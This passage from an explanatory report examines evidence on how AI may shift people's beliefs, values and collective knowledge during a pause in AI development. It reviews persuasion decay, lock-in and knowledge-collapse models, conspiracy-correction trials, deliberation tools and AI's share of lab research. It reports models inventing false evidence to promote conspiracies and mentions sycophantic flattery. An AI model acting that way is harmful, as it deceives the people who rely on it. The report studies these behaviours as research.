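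Repeated surveys would help because researchers could compare each person's answers over time. But a divorce or a new job could still change both someone's AI use and their moral views. Free Systems partly avoided this kind of problem in its study of elections by using primary dates, which chatbot users do not choose. When employers or school systems introduce the same assistant at different times, researchers could similarly compare people who got it early with people still waiting. They would have to start soon, before everyone has the assistant.

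## Mathematical models of change over years

No experiment on AI and people's views has lasted as long as a serious delay, so any forecast for five or twenty years depends on a model. A model can show what would happen if people forgot arguments at a certain rate or trusted AI to a certain degree, but not whether those assumptions are true.

### How small monthly effects could add up

As with the monthly conversations discussed earlier, the total depends on how much people forget. The model below is only an illustration and comes from no published study. Let x be how far an assistant has moved people's average opinion, in SD. Each month people keep a share r of that shift, and the assistant adds a new push e:

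x(next month) = r × x + e

In the basic income experiment, Velez and colleagues found a shift of 0.034 SD after about two months. If the shift starts at zero, the model gives e × (1 + r) after two months, so the measured shift determines e for any given r.

| Share kept each month (r) | Monthly push (e) | Shift after 5 years | Shift after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.024 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD |
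| 90% | 0.018 SD | 0.18 SD | 0.18 SD |
| 99% | 0.017 SD | 0.77 SD | 1.56 SD |
| 100% | 0.017 SD | 1.02 SD | 4.08 SD |

All four rows fit the same experimental result. If people keep 40% of the shift each month, it levels off almost immediately and is not a concern. If they forget nothing, five years would move someone from the median to about the 85th percentile. The 4 SD shift in the last row is not believable, because people would get used to the arguments long before they shifted that far.

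The experiment's weekly surveys are too imprecise to show which row is right. After one month the shift should be 0.024 SD if people keep 40% and 0.017 SD if they keep everything. The standard error (typical chance error) of the weekly estimates was at least 0.017 SD, more than twice the 0.007 SD difference.

The figure of 40% comes from survey experiments that questioned people again after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer follow-up of a study in which chatbots changed more minds than champion debaters did. The chatbots' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, so about a seventh of it remained. If the effect had shrunk by 60% every month, only about a thousandth of a point would have been left.

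Forgetting therefore seems to slow down, as it usually does. If 40% of an effect survives one month and a seventh survives ten months, then about 90% of what remains survives each month after the first. So r = 0.4 probably understates lasting change, though this estimate is rough because it combines different experiments. If a seventh of every push never fades, and the rest fades fast enough to leave 40% of the whole after a month, the same two-month result implies a change of 0.24 SD after five years and 0.86 SD after twenty. Nobody has tested whether that seventh is permanent.

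How long a change in people's views lasts may also depend on the subject. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compared chatbots that reasoned from moral duties with chatbots that reasoned from consequences. Two weeks later, participants' shift towards duties had partly faded, while the shift towards consequences had not changed significantly. With only about sixty people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

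### A narrower range of ideas

The illustration treats people as if they never influenced one another. Published models include that influence, which can make a small effect grow.

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, simulates a community of 25 people. Ideas lie along a bell-shaped curve, with common ones in the middle and rare ones at the ends. In each round, a person can pay full price for an idea from anywhere on the curve, pay less for an AI-supplied idea from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 ideas make up public knowledge, and people earn a reward for improving it:

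reward = distance from the truth before − distance from the truth after

The distance is 0 when public knowledge matches the true curve and 1 when the two don't overlap at all. Rare ideas become more valuable as people neglect them, which gives some people a reason to look for them.

In Peterson's simulations, the distance between public knowledge and the truth after nine generations is 0.09 if AI ideas cost the same as others, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper, and 0.40 if they are half price. Peterson reports that the 20% discount leaves public knowledge 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount.

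The collapse depends on turnover between generations. Every ten rounds, newcomers assume that existing public knowledge covers the full range of possible ideas, and the AI's range shrinks to match. Without turnover, the rare ideas thin out once and then the narrowing stops. A pause of decades would be long enough for this mechanism to operate, but a few months would not.

Peterson also assumes that the AI supplies a very narrow range of ideas. By default, it never supplies one more than 0.75 standard deviations from the average, which excludes over 40% of the distribution. If the limit is 2 standard deviations, the effect is minimal. People can also prevent much of the damage by quickly learning the value of rare ideas.

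Peterson used data to check the assumption that AI output is narrow, but did not check the forecast of collapse. Two small language models each listed twenty languages a hundred times. They named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although slightly more people use sign languages than speak Italian. Today's assistants are far more capable and will describe an obscure view to anyone who asks, but people have to know the view exists before they can ask about it. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) argues that similar outputs are harmless in themselves but become a problem when AI is much easier to use than the alternatives. What people see most often then influences which issues they think matter.

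### Feedback between users and models

In Peterson's simulation, the AI does not learn from what people believe. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model people and AI influencing each other. Their concern is lock-in, when beliefs or values have become very hard to reverse.

In the model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone keeps taking imperfect measurements. The AI also learns from the users' stated beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's answer a weight of λ₂. Users treat that answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own opinions coming back to them. They count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. Lock-in happens if

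(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the share of confidence that returns after one trip around the loop. With 100 users and both weights at 0.1, it equals 1. Above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add confidence only at a constant rate, so the group eventually stops responding to evidence.

λ₁ would probably shrink as the number of users grew, so the condition might not hold even with a billion users. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's answer more than their own. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

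The theorem also doesn't show how wrong the final belief would be. If 100 users start with independent errors, the average of their first measurements will be off by only about a tenth of a typical error, and the group could lock in a belief close to the truth. Errors that everyone shares would not cancel out, but the model assumes there are none. For values, there may be no true number, so only the loss of disagreement carries over.

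Lock-in disappears if people discount the AI's answer enough. Qiu and colleagues also list fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data as forces against lock-in. A strict training freeze would set λ₁ to zero and break the loop, although the frozen model could keep spreading any bias it already had.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people held views on four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's opinions. On every topic, they converged near one extreme. The researchers had told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the result is weak evidence about real people.

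The test on real data used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

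These results only weakly support the theory, because people can ask about fewer topics without changing their beliefs, and a new version may be useful for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops happened.

Other models suggest that the design of the loop matters a great deal. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox, an old puzzle about social learning. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but it need not leave a population better off, because copiers also copy outdated knowledge. Letting people learn for themselves when a copied answer fails solves the puzzle, while adding an AI that tracks the population's average belief does not.

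*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who learn from one another and from an AI trained on their beliefs. Some ways of weighting the AI's training data reliably improve learning across different conditions, but only if the AI updates slowly enough. By this reasoning, a slowdown could improve collective learning if it made companies retrain their models less often. In the model, using several AIs trained on local or specialised data also reliably improves learning, and replacing them with one general AI makes learning worse on at least one subject.

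### When AI replaces the effort of learning

An AI could damage shared knowledge even if everything it told people was accurate. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and adds a little to what all doctors know. If AI solves the case, the patient benefits, but the doctor has less reason to make the effort and other doctors learn nothing.

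Let X be the precision of general knowledge, L what the community learns in one period, and D how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. In simplified notation:

1 ÷ X(next period) = 1 ÷ (X + L) + D

L depends on how hard people work at learning and how many of them pool the results. With invented numbers, if D is 0.05 and L is 10, X stays at 10. If AI leads people to halve their effort and L falls to 5, X settles at about 7.8. But general knowledge also makes further learning worthwhile, so people make even less effort as X falls.

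Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about a third. Above 4, general knowledge can fall to a level from which it doesn't recover, and if the AI is accurate enough, it eventually disappears whatever its starting level. Below 4, there is no such level, but more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge. In both cases, improving the AI makes people better off at first but worse off beyond some point.

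The result holds only if people learn mainly for their own benefit and AI adds little to general knowledge. Better ways of pooling what people learn make collapse less likely. If AI makes discoveries of its own, as it already does in mathematics, general knowledge never falls to zero. The model is more worrying for fields such as ethics, where nobody can easily verify what AI adds.

In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without mathematics. The more reliable AI's answers are, the less reason people have to understand why they are true, and a society can lose its standards for justifying beliefs even while most of its beliefs remain correct.

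The strongest objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, expect it to vary widely. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties that keep them learning, but people who learn only to finish a task may stop. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that AI can make knowledge easier to share, for example by helping a programmer turn a quick fix into a public guide. If that effect is large enough, better AI increases general knowledge.

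In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical people in generations that never overlap. He argues that including older people and varied preferences would change its conclusions about stability. People who enjoy teaching might preserve knowledge after most others had stopped seeking it. This is a fair criticism of a model meant to describe decades, although an older generation can pass on only what it learned itself.

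Acemoglu and his co-authors did not test their model on data. The nearest evidence is the drop in Stack Overflow questions mentioned earlier, about a quarter over six months relative to comparable sites. Kallel and El Louadi note that programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company documents. They propose a more demanding test. If the model is right, AI's own advice should eventually get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing knowledge.

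The policy that follows from the model is almost the reverse of a training freeze. Regulators would first withhold AI's personalised advice so that people would rebuild their general knowledge, then allow it up to a fixed level of accuracy. A training freeze would hold AI's accuracy roughly constant. That would prevent a collapse if AI were still below the dangerous level of accuracy, but if AI had already passed it, a long freeze would only give the collapse time to happen.

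### Rival camps and machine-made culture

Some accounts have no equations but describe processes that the models leave out. Ozzie Gooen's sketch of epistemic lock-in, which Gooen labels speculative fiction, is about competition between AI systems in 2028 and assumes that people mostly get alignment right. The American right, left and centre each have a favourite assistant, while a few academics and hedge funds use a more accurate one that is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to. One of the partisan assistants becomes very good at making its users distrust the accurate one.

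People then let their assistants bet against one another. The accurate assistant wins at first, but its advantage shrinks. Many short-term decisions improve for everyone, but the groups disagree more on other questions because the assistants keep getting better at keeping their followers. The assistants compete hardest for undecided people, who are easier to win over than committed ones. By the time transformative AI arrives, most people with significant resources are loyal to one assistant.

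Bets would plausibly correct forecasts of inflation but not moral or religious views, which a bet can't settle. It is less plausible that people would stay so loyal to their assistants. In the basic income experiment, people with the covertly persuasive assistant were less willing to keep using it. But that assistant argued against its users' opinions, and people may be happy to keep one that agrees with them.

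*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, treats cultural evolution as a competition between ideas and customs to spread. Until now, ideas and customs have needed human hosts. This has limited the harm they could do, because a community that adopted a ruinous idea tended to fail, and the idea failed with it. If AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and choose between them, an idea could spread because it suits AI, even if it harms people. Faster cultural change would also give societies less time to build resistance to harmful ideas.

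Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Even another company's model could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

The example also supports a reply, because companies now usually train their public models not to behave like Sydney. During a delay, people would still pay for AI and make up most of the audience for what it produced, so ideas would still depend largely on them. The old safeguard was also weak, since slavery lasted for thousands of years in societies that prospered. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts of this kind for assuming that technology advances without interruption while people lose influence. A training freeze would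 be such an interruption, though AI systems already in use could still take over more of the work of making and spreading culture.

### Convergence or fragmentation

Peterson's model predicts that people's ideas will converge, while Gooen's sketch predicts rival camps. The same mechanism can produce either outcome, depending on who shares an AI. Suppose 1,000 people in Qiu and colleagues' model use one assistant, and both weights are 0.1. The left side of the condition is then 10, and everyone converges on one view. If half of them instead use a second assistant that learns only from its own users, the left side is 5 for each group. Each group still converges, but the two may converge on different views.

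Convergence and division could therefore happen at once. Earlier studies found that stories and scientific topics became more alike, which is evidence of convergence, but they did not follow groups loyal to rival assistants. Having several assistants could improve learning if each specialised in a subject, as the work on aggregation suggests, but it could divide a society if each served a different political camp.

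Measuring average opinion would not distinguish these outcomes, because two camps moving in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged. Researchers would need to look at the variance, a measure of how much people differ:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages

Here each group consists of the users of one assistant. Total variance falls if the whole society converges, but it may hardly change if society splits into camps, because the variance within groups falls while the variance between them rises.

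People who already agree may choose the same assistant, which would produce the second pattern without changing anyone's mind. Repeated surveys of people whose school or employer chose their assistant could rule this out. Companies could help by publishing when they retrain their models and on whose conversations, since feedback should narrow each group's range of views after retraining. To find out whether such changes last, researchers would also have to survey some of these people again years after they stopped using the assistant.

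## Trials of AI that corrects beliefs and helps groups deliberate

The argument against a delay depends on AI changing people for the worse on balance, so evidence that AI can improve judgment counts against it. Most of this evidence, like most of the evidence of harm, comes from short experiments with paid participants, and it has similar gaps.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, found that talking with ChatGPT can weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had doubted that facts could do this, since such beliefs seemed to meet needs other than accuracy. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. ChatGPT then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation or,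 in the control group, discussed something unrelated. According to Harvard Chan School's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs*, belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Someone who began 80% sure would end up about 64% sure and still lean towards the theory.

The effect was more durable than that of the political persuasion described earlier, which lost more than half its strength within a month. This may be because people often hear arguments about taxes or immigration but rarely hear new arguments that the moon landing was faked.

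The same three researchers have since tried to find out why the conversations work. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 participants in total, that changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The correction still worked when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or had the AI aim only to inform. A single message tailored to the person's reasons also worked. Only telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument substantially weakened the effect.

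The researchers designed the first experiment to detect a halving of the effect, with only about 130 participants in most versions, so it could have missed a loss of a fifth. Still, the result is encouraging by the standard used here, because people seem to have responded to reasons. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a trial with 955 participants, also found that the effect does not depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine.

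The method works on some politically charged beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Conversations that addressed each person's claims reduced their confidence more than simply telling them the claim was wrong. Also tailoring the argument to their values made no significant difference. The strongest believers changed most, although regression to the mean would produce some of that pattern.

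These are changes in factual beliefs, but one trial came closer to changing values. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues (*Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*) assigned 1,224 Americans who believed such a theory to talk to Claude or to enter one of two control groups. The conversations substantially reduced belief in the theory and improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had begun with unfavourable ones. Correcting a false belief can therefore reduce a prejudice that rests partly on it, even if the person's moral principles stay the same.

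A decade of such corrections would be worth much more if people also became better at judging new claims. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) offers a hint that they might. It tested corrections soon after the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, when an AI had far less evidence to use. The corrections still reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and people who had received one about the first attempt on Trump were later less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second. The paper describes the evidence for this later effect as much weaker than the evidence for the correction itself, and the two events were so similar that the same arguments may have applied to both.

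Most of these trials come from one overlapping group of researchers, so large replications by other teams would add a lot.

### AI that argues for a conspiracy

If people respond to facts, AI might spread false beliefs by making up facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each an AI that argued for or against it.

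The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. The difference in size could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o produced similar results. These effects are about 1.1 standard deviations (SD), much larger than those in the political experiments, but the SD was only about 11 points because everyone in this study began near the middle of the scale. With the 25-point SD from the earlier example, the same shifts would be about half an SD.

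On average, then, the AI was no better at persuading people of the truth than of the false theory. But it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

Simply telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments helped much more. Its case for the conspiracy then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its case against remained about as effective as before. Part of the reason is that in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often arguing against the theory once it began listing true facts.

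Even with the instruction, the AI could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, a practice called paltering.

The last experiment compared four newer models, all with their normal safeguards. The researchers told the models to promote the theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model told to promote the conspiracy | Change in belief, in points | Conversations in which it tried | Claims that were false |
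|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people believed the theory less afterward. This shows that a company can build a capable model that resists such misuse. Three of the four companies had not done so, though the models in the table are no longer the latest. During a long delay, someone who wanted to spread a false belief could also use an older model or remove the safeguards from one with downloadable weights.

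False beliefs spread less easily than participants' private opinions suggest. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, and those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public because a false claim can damage their reputation. But nobody posted anything in the experiment, and people may be less careful when they are angry or among friends.

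Corrections also reversed beliefs the AI had just created. In the first experiment, after people learned that the AI had misled them and then heard its false claims rebutted, their belief ended up 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction came minutes after the deception, from the researchers who had arranged it. Someone misled in ordinary life might wait years for a correction or never receive one.

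Across the four experiments, frequent users of AI changed their beliefs less, whether the AI was correcting or misleading them, while people who trusted AI more changed theirs more. Practice with AI during a delay might therefore make people harder to mislead, but also harder to correct. However, the frequent users chose to use AI often, so their experience may not have caused their resistance to persuasion.

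### Drafting statements that a group can accept

Societies also need ways to reach decisions when people disagree about more than facts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, 2024) describes the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind and named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Each member of a small group writes their view on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose the top drafts. Participants write criticisms of these, which the system uses to produce a revised statement.

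More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after deliberation. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, but the human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to do well, so this result does not show that the system can match a professional.

Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, worried that some minorities would be too small to influence the statement even if the decision affected them most. The voting rule does little to protect them, because in a group of five, a draft that three people prefer to every alternative will win however much the other two dislike it. Their protection comes from the drafting and revision, and Tessler and colleagues found that revised statements took account of dissenting views.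 Garson also pointed out that participants never explain their feelings to one another, so they miss one way of coming to understand their opponents.

A statement everyone can sign may also hide a disagreement the group needed to discuss. By the standard set out at the start, the system improves judgment if people consider criticisms they would otherwise have missed. It could make judgment worse if a group accepts smooth wording and stops arguing, especially if many groups use the same model.

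Some public consultations have given AI an easier task. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future on an online platform and voted on one another's proposals. AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then grouped and summarised the results. Many proposals won support from most voters, but there was no comparison group to show whether the AI improved people's reasoning. Every two months, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, uses an AI interface to ask a sample of people around the world about AI and draw out their reasons. CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. If so, many people might accept an AI mediator, some even if it mediated badly.

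### Talking to an AI from the other party

Americans tend to avoid talking about politics with supporters of the other party. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, 2026) measured this reluctance by offering people a choice between a three-minute conversation with an opponent and time spent thinking about their own death. On average, people found the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was human, and 5.1 minutes if it was an AI playing an opponent.

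In a later experiment, Democrats who had talked to an AI Republican felt 0.46 SD warmer towards Republicans than people who had chatted about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 0.05 SD, which was not statistically significant. Combining the results with those of an earlier experiment gave a difference of 0.12 SD after a week, so a little of the warmth may last.

Regular conversations would probably not add up to much at that rate of forgetting. If about 11% of the effect survives each week, someone who had one conversation every week would level off at

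0.46 ÷ (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.52 SD

straight after a conversation, and would be back to about 0.06 SD just before the next. People would also have to keep going. A more lasting benefit could come from what they do next. After a conversation with an AI opponent about immigration, 67% of people chose to talk to a real opponent rather than think about death, compared with 61% of the control group. If those human conversations led to friendships, the effect could outlast the original warmth, but nobody has followed participants for long enough to find out.

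The chatbots helped partly by correcting people's mistakes about the other side, but they also made mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.7 in their support for environmentally friendly shopping, and the AI Republican scored 3.1. Democrats guessed even lower, so the AI still moved them closer to the truth. But a Democrat who already had an accurate picture would have learned something false. If people relied on chatbots for many years to learn about their opponents, their beliefs might settle on the chatbots' exaggerated picture.

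*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested which conversations with AI reduce polarization most. The study randomly varied whether the AI belonged to the participant's party and whether it agreed with them on an issue they had chosen. The 1,983 participants rated their own party about 47 points warmer than the other party, on average, on a 100-point scale. Compared with talking to an ally who agreed, talking to an opponent who agreed cut this gap by 5.3 points. Talking to an ally who disagreed cut it by 3.1 points, mainly because people came to like their own party less.

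These conversations reduced hostility but did not change participants' positions on the issue. At least a month later, the differences in hostility were no longer significant. The calmer social media feeds described earlier had a much smaller effect, but people saw them every day without having to start a conversation.

### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes, a feature of X, lets volunteers add context to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it as helpful. The software infers each person's viewpoint from past ratings and fits an equation of this kind:

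rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for people who like a note because it suits their side. Publication depends only on the quality score, which typically needs to be at least about 0.40.

Suppose there are two camps of raters, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and the average and generosity terms add up to 0.2. Everyone in the first camp rates a partisan note as helpful, and nobody in the second does. The equation fits if the note's quality is 0.3 and its viewpoint is 0.5, so X does not publish it. A second note, which 75% of each camp finds helpful, has a quality of 0.55 and a viewpoint of 0, so X publishes it. X would still publish only the second note if the first camp supplied 90% of the raters, even though the partisan note would then have higher overall approval.

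Published notes appear to slow the spread of misleading posts. In a study of X, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that reposts and likes of a misleading post fell by nearly half after a note appeared. But most notes never get enough agreement to be published, especially on the most divisive subjects, and those that do often appear after the post has spread.

In July 2025, X began letting AI systems write notes, while people continued to decide which ones to publish. AI can write a note within minutes and cover posts that no volunteer would bother with. Raters then become the bottleneck and may struggle to keep up with thousands of drafts. If developers train the AI on which notes people rate as helpful, it may learn to write notes that sound fair to both camps without being accurate. Agreement between the camps would also be weaker evidence of accuracy if both consulted the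 same AI assistant before rating.

### Forecasting

Forecasts can test judgment because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Researchers often grade them with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast of something that happens scores 0.09, and lower scores are better.

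ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. In October 2025 the superforecasters were ahead, with an average score of about 0.08 against 0.10 for the best model (lower is better). Using a simple projection, the institute estimated that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. Models have improved greatly since then, so the gap has probably narrowed and may have closed.

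An accurate AI forecaster open to anyone would be valuable during a delay, for instance to estimate whether a rival country would honour an agreement to pause. But its record would consist mostly of questions that resolve within months. Success on those is weaker evidence that it can predict events decades away, and it isn't evidence that the AI can judge what people should value.

### Tools that could reward honesty

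Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* describes five designs. One would extend community notes to the whole internet. Another would highlight sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent the work they cite. A third would show how reliable anyone making a claim has been in the past, and a fourth would trace a claim or a set of data back to its source. The fifth combines tests for bias, flattery and manipulation in AI systems with a "pedantic mode" in which an assistant avoids statements that are even ambiguously misleading. That mode would address statements that are true but misleading, which claim-by-claim checks miss.

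Forethought hopes that such tools could make honesty the better strategy for people in public life. A politician who cares only about winning gains from a false claim if

benefit of the claim > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

In a hypothetical case, a misleading claim gains a politician 10 votes but would lose them 50 if exposed. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is only 5 votes, so the politician benefits from making the claim. If new tools raise that chance to 30%, the expected loss rises to 15 votes, more than the claim gains. This would change what politicians say to everyone, including people who never use the tools. But better detection achieves little if supporters don't mind being misled, because exposure then loses the politician almost no votes.

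Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI and long-term risk, has argued for developing such tools early, so that people have good judgment before they make the biggest decisions about AI. It may matter which systems people come to trust first, as Barnes also thought. An honest assistant needs time to build a record that gives people reason to trust it, and a delay would provide that time.

### What people choose when nobody pays them

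In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are fairly optimistic that users will favour truthful models. People have reasons to want accuracy when mistakes could lose them money or harm their health. Critics reply that people often reward agreement instead. The experiments on sycophancy support the critics, since participants trusted flattering advice more and were more eager to ask for it again.

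In the first two conspiracy experiments, people rated the AI that promoted their theory as more informative, more collaborative and better at arguing than the AI that challenged it. But when Costello and colleagues combined all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, people rated the AI that challenged the theory 0.23 standard deviations higher. Kim and colleagues' participants were less satisfied with the conversations that reduced hostility than with those that matched their expectations. All these ratings came from paid participants who could not choose another assistant.

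The limited evidence suggests that few people would choose to discuss politics with an AI, which is discouraging for tools that depend on such conversations. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics. If the same share of conspiracy believers talked to a chatbot and their belief fell by 20%, average belief among all conspiracy believers would fall by less than 0.2%. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the researchers who ran the original conspiracy study also doubted that many committed believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot. They suggested offering one to people who search for conspiracy-related terms.

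Some people seek out corrections. Users of X often tag its chatbot, Grok, under a post to ask whether the post is true, though some presumably do it to win an argument. Others get corrections from assistants they already use for other purposes. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, tested popular chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. If ordinary assistants are honest by default, people can benefit without choosing a tool for its honesty.

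The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse in Huo's test. ADM+S, an Australian research centre, found that Google's summaries generally rejected two conspiracy theories, but only cursorily, and that the answers changed with the wording of the search. Such summaries reach believers who would never agree to talk to a chatbot. But a bare statement that a theory is false resembles the one version of the conspiracy conversations that worked much less well, in which the AI gave no evidence for rejecting the theory.

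## Evidence about the people who build and govern advanced AI

Nearly all the studies described so far sampled the general public, but the argument against a delay is about the builders, a much smaller group. AI could change this group in three ways. Its members use AI heavily. They answer to voters, customers and staff whose views AI may shift. And if a delay lasts long enough, people who grew up with AI will replace them. AI companies have published detailed figures on how much their staff use AI, but those figures don't measure values or moral judgment, so any effect on either has to be inferred.

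### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI writes 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then review.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how people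 did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. Human graders might have reached a different figure.

By mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of the research staff, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the research priorities and decide whether to pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents write. Those decisions matter most to the argument against a delay. AI's measured part in them is reassuringly small, but the amount of text is a poor guide to influence. One short conversation with an assistant could turn a director against a pause, yet it would add almost nothing to a total that includes millions of lines of code.

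Writing code with AI probably has little direct effect on anyone's values. Among the Claude conversations described earlier, those about software had much less potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions than those about relationships. People who build AI presumably ask it for personal advice too, but the company figures don't cover that.

Outsiders can check only part of this. METR, a non-profit evaluator, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

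### Skill and supervision inside a laboratory

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude.

Some employees feared they were losing skills or failing to gain them. One explained that tracking down a hard bug alone teaches an engineer how the whole system works, and that this happens less when Claude goes straight to the problem. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to check Claude's work but may lose those skills by relying on it. Other employees were relaxed about this. One thought the skills would come back if needed, and some practised without Claude to stay sharp. Employees tended to trust Claude more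 as they used it. One engineer compared it to Google Maps, used at first for unfamiliar routes and now even for the daily commute.

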